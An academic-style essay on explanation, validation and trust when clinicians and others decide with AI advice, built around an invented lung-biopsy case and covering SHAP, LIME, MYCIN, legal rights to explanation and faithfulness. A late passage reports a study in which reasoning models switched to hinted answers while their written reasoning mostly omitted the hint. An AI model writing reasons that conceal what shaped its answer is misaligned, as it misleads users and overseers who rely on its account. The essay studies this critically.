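# Explanation, validation and trust in decisions made by people with AI advice

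## How a person and a machine reach a decision together

Many decisions that a trained person once made alone now begin with a computer's advice. A radiologist sees a program's estimate of whether a shadow on a scan is cancer, a loan officer sees a predicted chance of default, and a judge setting bail sees a score for the risk that the defendant will not come back to court. The person can follow the advice or ignore it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments on such decisions, with tasks ranging from predicting rearrest and reading chest X-rays to choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. Made-up tasks are easy for lay people to learn, but the results may not apply in a hospital. The usual reason for involving both a person and a computer is that people working alone can be inaccurate, while full automation in medicine, lending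 or criminal justice raises safety, ethical and legal concerns.

A human-machine decision system consists of a person and a machine that together produce one decision, with the machine advising and the person deciding. People tend to want three things from the machine: an explanation of its advice, evidence that it works, and grounds for trusting it. Whether an explanation also provides that evidence and those grounds depends on who knows what, and when, so it helps to consider a particular decision.

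### A spot on a scan

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man has a chest scan at a regional hospital that shows an 11-millimetre spot in his right lung. The hospital uses a model that reads chest scans and advises for or against a biopsy, in which a clinician uses a needle to take lung tissue to be tested for cancer. For this man, the model's output is "biopsy", with a 0.30 probability of cancer. Its developers built it from scans at two large university hospitals abroad. The man's clinician also has the scan, along with information the model doesn't receive. He had pneumonia two months ago, which can leave a spot that later fades, and he takes blood thinners, which make the needle more dangerous.

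*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes the parts of such a system. A case has features $x$ that both the model and the person can use, here the scan, and features $v$ that may be available only to the person, here the pneumonia and the blood thinners. The model uses $x$ to produce a confidence $b$ that the condition is present, here 0.30. The person forms her own confidence $h$ before she sees $b$. She then makes a decision $a$ (1 for biopsy, 0 for none). The truth is $y$ (1 for cancer, 0 for none), and the utility $u(a,y)$ is a number for how good or bad the combination of decision and truth is.

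The best decision is the one with the higher expected utility given both confidences. Write $p$ for the probability of cancer given $h$ and $b$ together. Let $G = u(1,1)-u(0,1)$ be the gain from a biopsy when there is cancer, and $S = u(0,0)-u(1,0)$ the gain from sparing a patient who has none. A biopsy is worth doing when

$$p\,G > (1-p)\,S, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{S}{G+S}.$$

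If finding a cancer matters nine times as much as sparing a healthy patient the needle, the threshold is 0.10, and 0.30 is well above it. If the blood thinners cut $G$ from 9 to 6 and raise $S$ from 1 to 1.5, the threshold doubles to 0.20. If the recent pneumonia also lowers $p$ to 0.15, the right decision is to wait and scan again, even though 0.30 may be exactly right for patients with scans like this one in general. When the screen shows "biopsy", that advice depends on a threshold somebody chose, and the clinician may never have been told what it was.

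The clinician is worth including in the decision because she knows things the model doesn't. Her reading of the scan is harder to combine with the model's, because both rely on the same image. If the ragged edge of the spot alarmed her and also raised the model's score, the two judgments are largely one piece of evidence, and she will be too confident if she counts it twice. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses its effect on a decision-maker who has private information and then receives a machine's signal. When the two sources overlap heavily, the mistake does so much harm that giving the person advice is never the best arrangement, and it is better to let either the person or the machine decide alone. This is a theorem about a stylised decision-maker, and it doesn't establish how badly real clinicians double-count.

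The order of events matters for the same reason. In the workflow that *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) treats as standard, the person makes an independent judgement before consulting the machine, so that judgement counts as a separate signal. In a busy clinic, the advice may already be on the screen when the scan opens, in which case there is effectively no independent $h$.

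To learn from practice when to follow the model, a doctor needs enough past patients for each combination of her confidence and the model's. If she sorts her own confidence into five levels and the model's into ten, there are fifty combinations. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that for any learning method there are situations in which the expected regret (the utility lost over $T$ cases, compared with the best possible rule) grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\cdot|\mathcal{B}|\cdot T}$, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ and $|\mathcal{B}|$ are the numbers of levels. Learning is easier if cancer never becomes less likely as either confidence rises, because she then needs only one cut-off on the model's confidence for each level of her own.

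Even this assumes that she always finds out the truth. A doctor who starts an antibiotic before the laboratory culture is back finds out, whichever drug she chose, but a clinician who decides against a biopsy may wait months for an answer or never get one.

### Three questions about one piece of advice

So experience on the ward will leave gaps, and the clinician has three separate things to ask.

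- Why did the model advise a biopsy for this man? The question calls for an explanation, which is information about what lay behind the advice.
- Does it work on patients like mine? The question calls for validation, which is evidence that the model performs well enough for this use in a hospital like this one.
- Should I follow it now? The question calls for trust, which is her willingness to depend on the model when an error could hurt someone.

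The answers can easily differ. A display might show that the model's output depended on the spot, as a radiologist would hope, while the same model misses one cancer in three on the older scanners of a regional hospital. A careful trial might show that patients do better when clinicians use the model, without showing how it works. Even if both of those answers are good, she might still be right to decline the advice this afternoon because of the blood thinners.

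### What a machine can add to its advice

A bare label is the least a system can offer. Lai and colleagues use the phrase "AI assistance elements" for the prediction and whatever comes with it, including figures for the model's general performance. These are the main kinds of information that a system can attach to advice on a single case:

- Feature scores divide the credit for an output among the inputs. If the model's average output is 0.08, the scores for this man might be +0.14 for the size of the spot, +0.11 for its ragged edge and −0.03 for a fleck of calcium, which brings the total to 0.30.
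- Heat maps colour the regions of an image that weighed most in the output. The colour might sit over the spot or, more worryingly, over a label in the corner of the scan.
- Similar cases are past examples that resemble the new one, such as four earlier scans with spots of this shape, three of them harmless.
- Counterfactuals describe a small change to the case that would have changed the advice: with a spot of 6 millimetres, the output would have been "no biopsy".
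- Stated probabilities put a number on the prediction. If the number is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with an output of 0.30 have cancer.
- Written reasons are sentences from a language model, for example that the spot has a ragged edge and lies in the upper part of the lung, where cancers are more common.

LIME and SHAP are the dominant methods for computing feature scores. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula holds only for cases close to the original. SHAP starts from the model's average output, as in the example above, and divides the difference between that average and the output for this case among the features. It uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint profit fairly among partners.

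Most items on the list are about the model and only some are about the patient, and a reader can mistake one for the other. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare in which an algorithm chose example images, with and without a collapsed lung, to teach radiologists how the classifier decides. The radiologists could predict the classifier's answer better than they could predict the condition. The examples succeeded in explaining the model, but the radiologists still needed another way to settle the diagnosis.

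### Black boxes

Most of these methods exist because the model is a black box. Pieters (2010), in *Explanation and Trust*, distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. In the ordinary one, a black box turns inputs into outputs by workings that we do not know. A model can be a black box because its owner keeps the workings secret, or because they are open but of no use to anyone. A complete answer to why the biopsy model's output was 0.30 may well exist as millions of numbers multiplied and added in a known order, but no clinician could use it. LIME avoids this difficulty by experimenting on the model from outside, without examining its workings, a strategy that Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call model induction. The result is an approximation to the model, and it can be a poor one.

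The other meaning comes from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who calls anything a black box, including people and institutions, if its supporting network goes unnoticed because everyone is used to it. Pieters points out that paper voting is more of a black box in this sense than electronic voting, because its long history has hidden both its risks and its safeguards. Hospitals contain many black boxes of this kind. For example, clinicians act on a blood count without thinking about the people who calibrate the analyser. Below, "black box" has its ordinary meaning, but Latour's is a reminder that people depend on many things that nobody has explained to them.

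### From MYCIN to language models

Explaining a machine's advice was simpler when the machine reasoned with rules that human experts had supplied, as MYCIN did. A group at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. Under one of its rules, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard stain) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could question the program. If MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, for example, the doctor could type WHY, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply, with the conditions already met and the one still open. A second WHY moved up to the larger goal that rule served, and HOW moved back down to show where an earlier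 finding had come from. In one sample session, the doctor asks how the program established the result of the stain, and it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These explanations were English translations of the rules that produced the advice. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group's own retrospective, traces the facility to a debugging command that let Edward Shortliffe display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group realized only then that an English version might partly justify the program's questions to a physician. A later survey of 200 physicians ranked high-quality explanation first among the requirements for an acceptable system. This is good evidence of what physicians say they want, but the survey did not test how explanations affect their decisions. By then the group's reasons for explaining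 were understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The last two concern winning the user over, so the group was already hoping at this early stage that explanation would bring trust.

MYCIN could display a rule but had no record of why the rule's conclusion followed from its conditions. This mattered most to students trying to learn from the program. Explanations from other expert systems of the period were no better. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) found that the explanations were often just a log of the rules applied, which non-experts struggled to follow, and that in many cases only the developers used them.

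Research on trust began with people who studied the operators of machines. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a surge of interest in computer-based decision aids in the early 1980s. Early studies soon found users accepting advice that was clearly wrong or irrelevant. Researchers also worried about operators who ignored sound information from their control systems. In 1987 Muir proposed a model of how a user's trust could come to match what a decision aid deserves. *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ingram, 2023) summarises her four recommendations: making the system's trustworthiness easier to perceive, partly through more transparent decisions; showing users how reliable it is and where its limits lie; giving the person the greater authority over decisions; and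 finding and correcting mistaken beliefs about the system in training. Explanation has a place in the first recommendation, while validation is closer to the second. A 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke suggested that even good information might not be enough. Mehrotra and colleagues report that information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to its real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

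DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, formulated the Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 so that users could better understand, trust and manage AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists his work for the programme's group on the psychology of explanation, some forty years after he had helped to write MYCIN's explanation facility.

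A slide in Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) compares current systems with the kind the XAI programme hoped to build. The current system labels a picture as a cat, with a probability of 0.93, and leaves the user wondering "Why did you do that?", "When do you succeed?" and "When can I trust you?". The future system adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. On the slide, this answers all the user's questions, but these features explain only why the system chose the label. The user still learns almost nothing about how often the classifier fails, or on which pictures. The programme tested its ideas on people, 12,700 by Turek's count. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but an explanation improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for it to help.

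The same slides include a network that identifies a downy woodpecker and adds, in a full sentence, that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown. Gunning and Aha explain that a second network could be trained to write such sentences without explicitly identifying the features inside the first. Language models now routinely write fluent reasons for their own advice. A clinician who asks one why it favours a biopsy gets a paragraph about the ragged edge and the upper lobe. MYCIN's WHY displayed the rule in use at that moment, whereas the language model generates new text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the ragged edge played any part in the advice.

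## What an explanation must do, and for whom

Whether a language model's paragraph about a ragged edge explains its advice depends partly on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers usually start from the idea that an explanation answers a why-question. A clinician who sees "biopsy" on the screen and asks why wants her own question answered, and information that answers someone else's question may be useless to her.

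### Why this rather than that

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), breaks a why-question into three parts:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

The topic $P_k$ is the fact to explain. The contrast class $X$ is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation $R$ determines what counts as an answer, such as a cause or a purpose. An answer takes the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". The answer is correct if the topic is true, the other members of $X$ are false, $A$ is true, and $A$ bears the relation $R$ to the topic and its contrasts. People rarely say which alternatives they have in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam and not Eve, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away, and the two questions need different answers.

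"Why did the model advise a biopsy?" is ambiguous in the same way. In the invented case, the feature scores (+0.14 for size, +0.11 for the ragged edge, −0.03 for calcium) raised the output from 0.08, the average, to 0.30. Suppose the screen shows "biopsy" for any output of 0.10 or more, and the contributions simply add up. Those scores fully explain why the output was 0.30 rather than 0.08. Someone comparing this man with a patient whose spot was identical except for an ordinary edge needs to know only about the edge.

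The clinician, though, wants to know why the advice was a biopsy rather than another scan in three months, and neither feature alone explains that. The output would have been 0.19 with an ordinary edge and 0.16 with an ordinary size, both still above the 0.10 threshold for a biopsy. The advice depends on the two features together and on the threshold. A display that mentions only the ragged edge would be accurate but wouldn't answer her question.

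The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this idea into AI research with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller concluded that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't mention the alternative, which he calls the foil. They expect to hear one or two causes out of the many that contributed. People giving explanations also fit them to what the listener already believes, as they do in conversation. A screen with forty feature scores leaves the reader to pick out the important causes, compare the outcome with the foil and relate the explanation to what they already believe.

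In medicine, the foil is often the clinician's own opinion. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, quotes a clinician who would open the explanation if the system rated a patient as high-risk and the clinician disagreed, but probably wouldn't if they agreed. This is one person's remark, but it suggests a practical reason to record the clinician's judgement before showing the advice, since that judgement gives the system the foil.

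Older systems rarely offered this kind of answer. Nunes and Jannach reviewed 190 papers that proposed a way of generating explanations or described a tool with an explanation facility. In 37 of them, the user could ask why the system wanted a piece of information, as MYCIN's users could. Only 13 let the user ask why the system had not given some other output. They searched the literature in August 2016, and researchers have since developed many methods for producing counterfactuals, which answer that question.

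Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon, in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), objected that van Fraassen places no limit on the relevance relation, so a strange enough choice of relation would let any truth explain any other. A horoscope could then explain a patient's scan if the patient thought the planets were relevant to it. The objection seems right, and it matters for the view that a good explanation is whatever suits the user. For a machine's advice, a natural limit is that the answer must describe what produced the advice, even though the person asking decides what the question is.

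### One biopsy, five purposes

Oliver Buchholz applies the same thought to the choice of method in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He treats explanation methods as instruments and asks what topic they should explain, to which stakeholder, and for what goal. Different answers call for different instruments, so whether SHAP is a good method depends on the topic, stakeholder and goal. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, add that a system can only offer explanations that its access to its own workings allows. In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to establish who is responsible for the damage to the wall.

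The biopsy advice has at least as many audiences.

| Purpose | Who wants the explanation | What it would have to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | A developer | Whether the output followed the spot, the type of scanner or a label on the image |
| Checking one piece of advice | The clinician | Which findings the model used, which it never received, and where the threshold lies |
| Contesting a decision | A patient who objects to it | The facts that counted, so that he can correct them, and what would have changed the result |
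| Learning | A trainee radiologist | Why ragged spots are more often cancer |
| Persuading | A doctor or vendor who wants agreement | Whatever will move the listener |

No single explanation does all five jobs. Feature scores are a start for the developer, who will also want to see the training data and many other cases. The scores leave out the clinician's threshold and don't show her that the model never received information about the pneumonia or the blood thinners. The patient can check that the spot measures 11 millimetres, but he can't tell whether a different measurement would have spared him the biopsy. The trainee learns that a ragged edge scored +0.11, but not that tumours often have ragged edges because they grow into the surrounding tissue. A vendor might prefer to leave out the calcium, which counts against the biopsy.

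An explanation written to persuade can work against checking, because it succeeds whenever the clinician agrees with the advice, even when she should reject it. Measuring the system's impact is another purpose, with its own requirements.

Published work has been vague about all this. Nunes and Jannach sorted explanations by nine purposes, which they adapted from earlier lists:

- transparency, or showing how the system works
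- effectiveness, or helping people decide well
- trust
- persuasiveness
- satisfaction
- education
- scrutability, or letting users tell the system that it is wrong
- efficiency
- debugging

Most papers didn't state a purpose, so the reviewers searched the text for sentences that implied one. They found a single purpose in 124 papers (65 per cent) and none in 21 (11 per cent). Transparency was the most common purpose, followed by effectiveness. On Buchholz's view, that ranking is a little worrying, because showing how a system works is a means to an end that someone still has to specify. Some researchers expected trust to follow from transparency. Only 40 of the 190 papers evaluated their explanations with anything more than a toy example.

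Recent interviews and surveys in medicine show that audiences differ in what they want explained. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines, while the experts stressed technical characteristics and performance figures. The people who build these systems would therefore tend to supply information other than what the clinicians asked for.

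The need for explanation varies even among clinicians. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse sees less need for a complex explanation when a system predicts which bed a patient will need than when it distinguishes pneumonia from another lung disease. Another nurse expects junior staff to need explanations more than senior staff do. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a doctor examining the gut with a camera may need the location of the abnormality and the features that point to competing diagnoses, whereas the patient needs to hear in plain language what the result means and whether it changes their options.

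*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study that presented clinical scenarios to physicians and to people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-in patients reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual reasoning. That fits the table, since patients have an obvious interest in what could have gone differently. Satisfaction is a weak measure, however, because people can like an explanation that doesn't serve its purpose.

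### The right to an explanation

European law sets a minimum for explanations meant to help people contest a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted that right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating firm. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment found the customer's credit too weak. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A firm that claims trade secrecy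 must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The Court reasoned that people need the information to challenge the decision, and that a page of algebra doesn't help most of them do that. Its suggestion is close to a counterfactual. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) note in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, that counterfactuals need not reveal a system's inner workings, so they can also protect a firm's intellectual property.

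This part of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a person's final approval doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the rule. In 2023, in a case about the German firm SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that explicitly covers decisions people make using a machine's output. Someone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex, which includes those for credit scoring and emergency triage. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list, so the man with the spot on his lung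 probably could not rely on Article 86. The article is due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for the listed systems to as late as December 2027.

### Reasons, workings and meaning

An explanation can aim to reassure someone or to help them choose. Pieters bases this distinction on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust. Confidence means relying on something without considering the alternatives, as people rely on the electricity supply. Trust, defined more narrowly than in ordinary use, means deciding to rely on something after weighing the risks and alternatives. Explanation-for-confidence gives reasons why an output or a system is good without revealing how the system works. Explanation-for-trust describes how the system works, and so exposes some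 of its risks.

Pieters's main example is electronic voting. Dutch municipalities used to choose one voting method for all their citizens, so voters had nothing to compare. For years it was enough for the government to tell them that the machines were fast, accurate and accredited. British pilot schemes offered several voting methods, so voters needed to know how each one protected the ballot. The Dutch approach failed when a pressure group made people compare the machines with paper, because telling them the machines were accredited did not explain how the votes were protected.

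Users of expert systems first ask why the advice is good, and only those who suspect an error go on to ask how the program arrived at it. They may then ask why it uses those steps, which usually only the designer can answer. Pieters adds that too much detail defeats either kind of explanation. A user who wanted a brief indication but receives a full reasoning trace may lose confidence, and publishing a voting machine's source code explains nothing to most voters. In tests of a Dutch internet voting system, overly complicated procedures for verifying votes reduced trust.

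Pieters gives too little credit to ways of informing a choice other than explaining how a system works. The scheme puts accreditation and evidence of accuracy under explanation-for-confidence, alongside superficial reassurance, because they don't explain the system's workings. But a hospital choosing between two biopsy models is weighing risks and alternatives, which is what Luhmann calls trust, and the models' error rates on patients like its own may matter more to it than how they work.

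*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), published by NIST, makes a different distinction. It reserves "explanation" for an accurate description of the mechanism behind an output and uses "interpretation" for what the output means for the user's goals. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. (Machine-learning researchers often use "interpretable" differently, for a model simple enough to read directly.) Broniatowski draws on fuzzy-trace theory, according to which people store both the exact details of what they see and a simple gist, and prefer to decide using the simplest gist that still makes a meaningful distinction.

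In another of his examples, a model advises against antibiotics for a patient with a sore throat because the probability of a bacterial illness is 5 to 10 per cent. An explanation shows how the patient's symptoms and their coefficients produce that figure. An interpretation states that antibiotics are almost certain not to help, that they could cause side effects, and that needless use harms others by promoting resistance.

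The interpretation is far more useful to a busy doctor, but it contains a judgement that the explanation does not. Whoever turns a number into a gist decides how much the number matters, and the doctor may weigh it differently. Broniatowski describes the chance that antibiotics would help as "virtually nil", but accepts that an expert might still prescribe them on the principle that it is better to be safe than sorry. In the biopsy case, a 10 per cent chance of cancer was just enough to make the biopsy worthwhile. On van Fraassen's account, a mechanism and a meaning can both answer why-questions, with different relevance relations, so we need not choose which one to call an explanation.

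### Faithful and plausible

However well it fits its purpose, an explanation can be false. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the advice, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to the reader. NIST's four principles keep the two apart. Under the "meaningful" principle, the intended audience must be able to understand the explanation. "Explanation accuracy" requires it to reflect the system's actual process. Phillips and colleagues point out that the first doesn't guarantee the second, and that both are separate from whether the system's decision was right. (Their fourth principle asks a system to recognise when it is outside its limits.)

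Gilpin and colleagues describe a heat map of a cancer image that highlights the name of the hospital. A clinician would immediately reject this as a medical reason, but it may be an accurate account of a faulty model, which is what a developer needs. The reverse case is more dangerous. The heat map highlights the lesion and the clinician accepts the explanation, but the output depended on something else.

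People are poor judges of whether an explanation is faithful because they can't see the AI's process, so they judge the explanation by how well it fits what they already think. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor preferred one method of explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians to compare explanations of diagnoses from medical images. The physicians rated a box drawn around the abnormality together with a written report above the other formats, including for understandability and completeness. Half of the participants also trusted false diagnoses across the methods tested. Together these results show that a high rating should give little reassurance, though neither measures faithfulness. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively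 Misinformed Patient* describes a larger study in which persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust an AI's answer about a skin condition, whether or not the answer was right.

An experiment that Ellen Langer and two colleagues published in 1978 found that an empty reason made people more likely to grant a small favour but not a larger one. An experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed to a bare request, 93 per cent agreed when the experimenter added "because I have to make copies", and 94 per cent agreed when given a real reason. With twenty pages, 24 per cent agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42 per cent agreed when given a real one. Gilpin and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people accept almost anything shaped like an explanation, but it supports a narrower conclusion, that people accept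 empty reasons when little is at stake for them. It doesn't follow that a clinician would accept one when deciding on a biopsy, though she might if it were her sixtieth scan of the day.

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg concluded in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that researchers should not measure an explanation's faithfulness by people's opinions of it. Researchers can instead alter the model and check whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned numbers inside image classifiers with random ones, erasing what the classifiers had learned. A heat map that depends on that learning should then change completely. With some popular methods, the maps hardly changed and still looked convincing, so they must have depended on something else, such as the edges in the picture.

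### What the reader fills in

Even if a heat map passes such tests and the colour marks the region that mattered, the clinician learns only where the model was sensitive. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam call what remains unexplained the interpretability gap in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). In their example, a map highlights part of a chest X-ray that the model has labelled as pneumonia. The model may have responded to the cloudy patch that a radiologist would look for, to the outline of the heart, or to a texture that the X-ray machine left in the image. The map is the same in each case, and readers tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used.

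Numerical explanations leave a similar gap. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a hypothetical system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. A clinician will naturally infer that sepsis lowered the blood pressure, and may treat the patient more urgently as a result. But the score shows only that low blood pressure raised the model's output, which would be equally true if a new drug had lowered the blood pressure. The temptation to infer a cause is strong because, as *Explainable AI in healthcare* points out, the relevant explanations for many stakeholders are causal.

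Heat maps and scores are still useful, but more for finding a model's faults than for showing that it has none. Broniatowski reproduces a well-known LIME output for a photograph of a husky that a classifier had labelled a wolf. The output highlighted the snow in the background, so a developer needs to infer little to see the fault. If it had highlighted the animal's face, the classifier might have been using the eyes, the fur or the lighting, and the developer would know only that it was less likely to have relied on the snow.

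### Approximate reasons and false ones

The second objection is that a post hoc explanation, produced after the advice by a separate method, may not give the real reasons. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and the user may not know where. Even an explanation that reproduces every output might use different features to do so. Rudin prefers models that people can read directly, and she disputes the common assumption that these must be less accurate.

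Will Fleisher replies in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that scientists explain things with false models all the time. The ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas ($R$ is here a physical constant). It treats molecules as points that take up no space and don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, yet the law explains why the pressure in a sealed tyre rises on a hot day. What it leaves out makes little difference to that question, and leaving it out lets people see what does. Fleisher argues that post hoc explanations can work in the same way. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* in fact defines explanations as "simplified representations" of how a model makes its predictions, so simplification is what the field is openly offering.

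I think most philosophers of science would grant that this answers Rudin's dilemma, at least to the extent that inaccuracy alone does not disqualify an explanation.

The gas law example doesn't show that any particular explanation has kept the right details. Engineers know roughly when the gas law fails, at high pressures and low temperatures, and they have independent evidence about what gases consist of. A clinician reading a LIME explanation usually has neither kind of knowledge.

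A developer can obtain some of it by measuring how closely LIME's simple formula matches the model's outputs on the altered copies of the scan, and how far the match extends. Rudin's worry that the formula may use different features from the model is harder to settle that way. If large spots in the training scans usually had ragged edges as well, a formula based on size could imitate a model that responds mainly to edges. The developer would have to alter each feature while holding the other fixed, and see which change affects the model's output.

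The problem is more acute with the reasons language models write, because no fitted formula connects the text to the output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or a marker in the question's hidden data. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

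Both models date from early 2025, and planted hints are an artificial kind of influence, so the percentages don't carry over to a current model reading a scan. The comparison's great strength is that the researchers knew what had changed the answer. Fleisher's defence of idealised models can't cover these explanations, because they left out what had changed the answer, whereas the ideal gas law leaves out details that hardly affect it.

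A clinician can use the same method. If the referral letter mentions that a senior colleague suspects cancer, she can delete that sentence and submit the case again, several times if the model's answers vary. If the advice regularly changes from "biopsy" to "no biopsy", the colleague's opinion influenced the original advice, even if the written reasons focus on the ragged edge.

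## Explaining in order to measure impact

Deleting the senior colleague's sentence and resubmitting the case measures one kind of impact, the effect of an input on the advice. A hospital director who asks about the model's impact probably means another kind, perhaps whether the model helps clinicians make better biopsy decisions or whether patients end up healthier. An explanation can be excellent evidence about one of these effects without being evidence about the others.

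### Three kinds of impact

SHAP scores measure the influence of an input on the advice. Let $g(T)$ be the model's average output over cases that share this patient's values for the features in the set $T$. With $m$ features in all, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\,\not\ni\, i}\frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[g(T\cup\{i\})-g(T)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in the average output when feature $i$ joins the set, and the fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the features could join. For example, a simple model might use only the size and edge of a spot. Its output averages 0.08 over all patients, 0.14 over those whose spot is the same size as this man's, 0.12 over those whose spot has the same kind of edge, and 0.30 over those who match him on both. Size adds 0.06 if it joins first and 0.18 if it joins second, so its score is the average, 0.12. The edge adds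 0.04 if it joins first and 0.16 if it joins second, so its score is 0.10. The two scores add up to 0.22, the difference between the average for all patients and his 0.30.

That calculation uses only the model's outputs, not data on the patient's health or on what the clinician did with the advice, so the scores can't show that either has improved.

To measure how an explanation affects decisions, researchers have to compare what people decide with and without it. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) describes four arrangements: the person alone, the machine alone, the person with the machine, and the person with the machine and an explanation. If researchers randomly assign who gets the explanation, the difference between the last two arrangements is its effect. Testing the machine alone is still useful, because an explanation might improve people's decisions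 and still leave them doing worse than the machine. This comparison tests the explanation as a trial tests a drug, whereas a SHAP score is itself a measurement of how much an input contributed to the machine's output.

The remaining kind of impact is the whole system's effect on the people it is used on. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists six types of explanation. One is a "rationale explanation", which gives the reasons for a decision. Another is an "impact explanation", which covers what an organisation has done to consider and monitor the system's effects on individuals and society. The impact explanation should help people judge whether they want to take part, and it may reassure them, so it often works best before the decision. The man with the spot on his lung would learn what could follow from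 a biopsy and from waiting, and how the hospital plans to watch for harm.

A hospital could write all of that before the model had advised on any patient. It would tell patients what the hospital had foreseen, which they may well want to know, but it wouldn't establish that they do better when clinicians use the model. That takes an impact study, which is a form of validation.

### From the purpose to the measure

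The case for fixing the measure first can be set out in three premises.

1. People give explanations as a means to something else, such as a better decision or a successful appeal.
2. A means is good to the extent that it brings about its end.
3. How far an explanation does so depends on who uses it, for what task, and what counts as a good result.

It follows that anyone who wants to know whether an explanation is good must settle the task and the measure before choosing the explanation.

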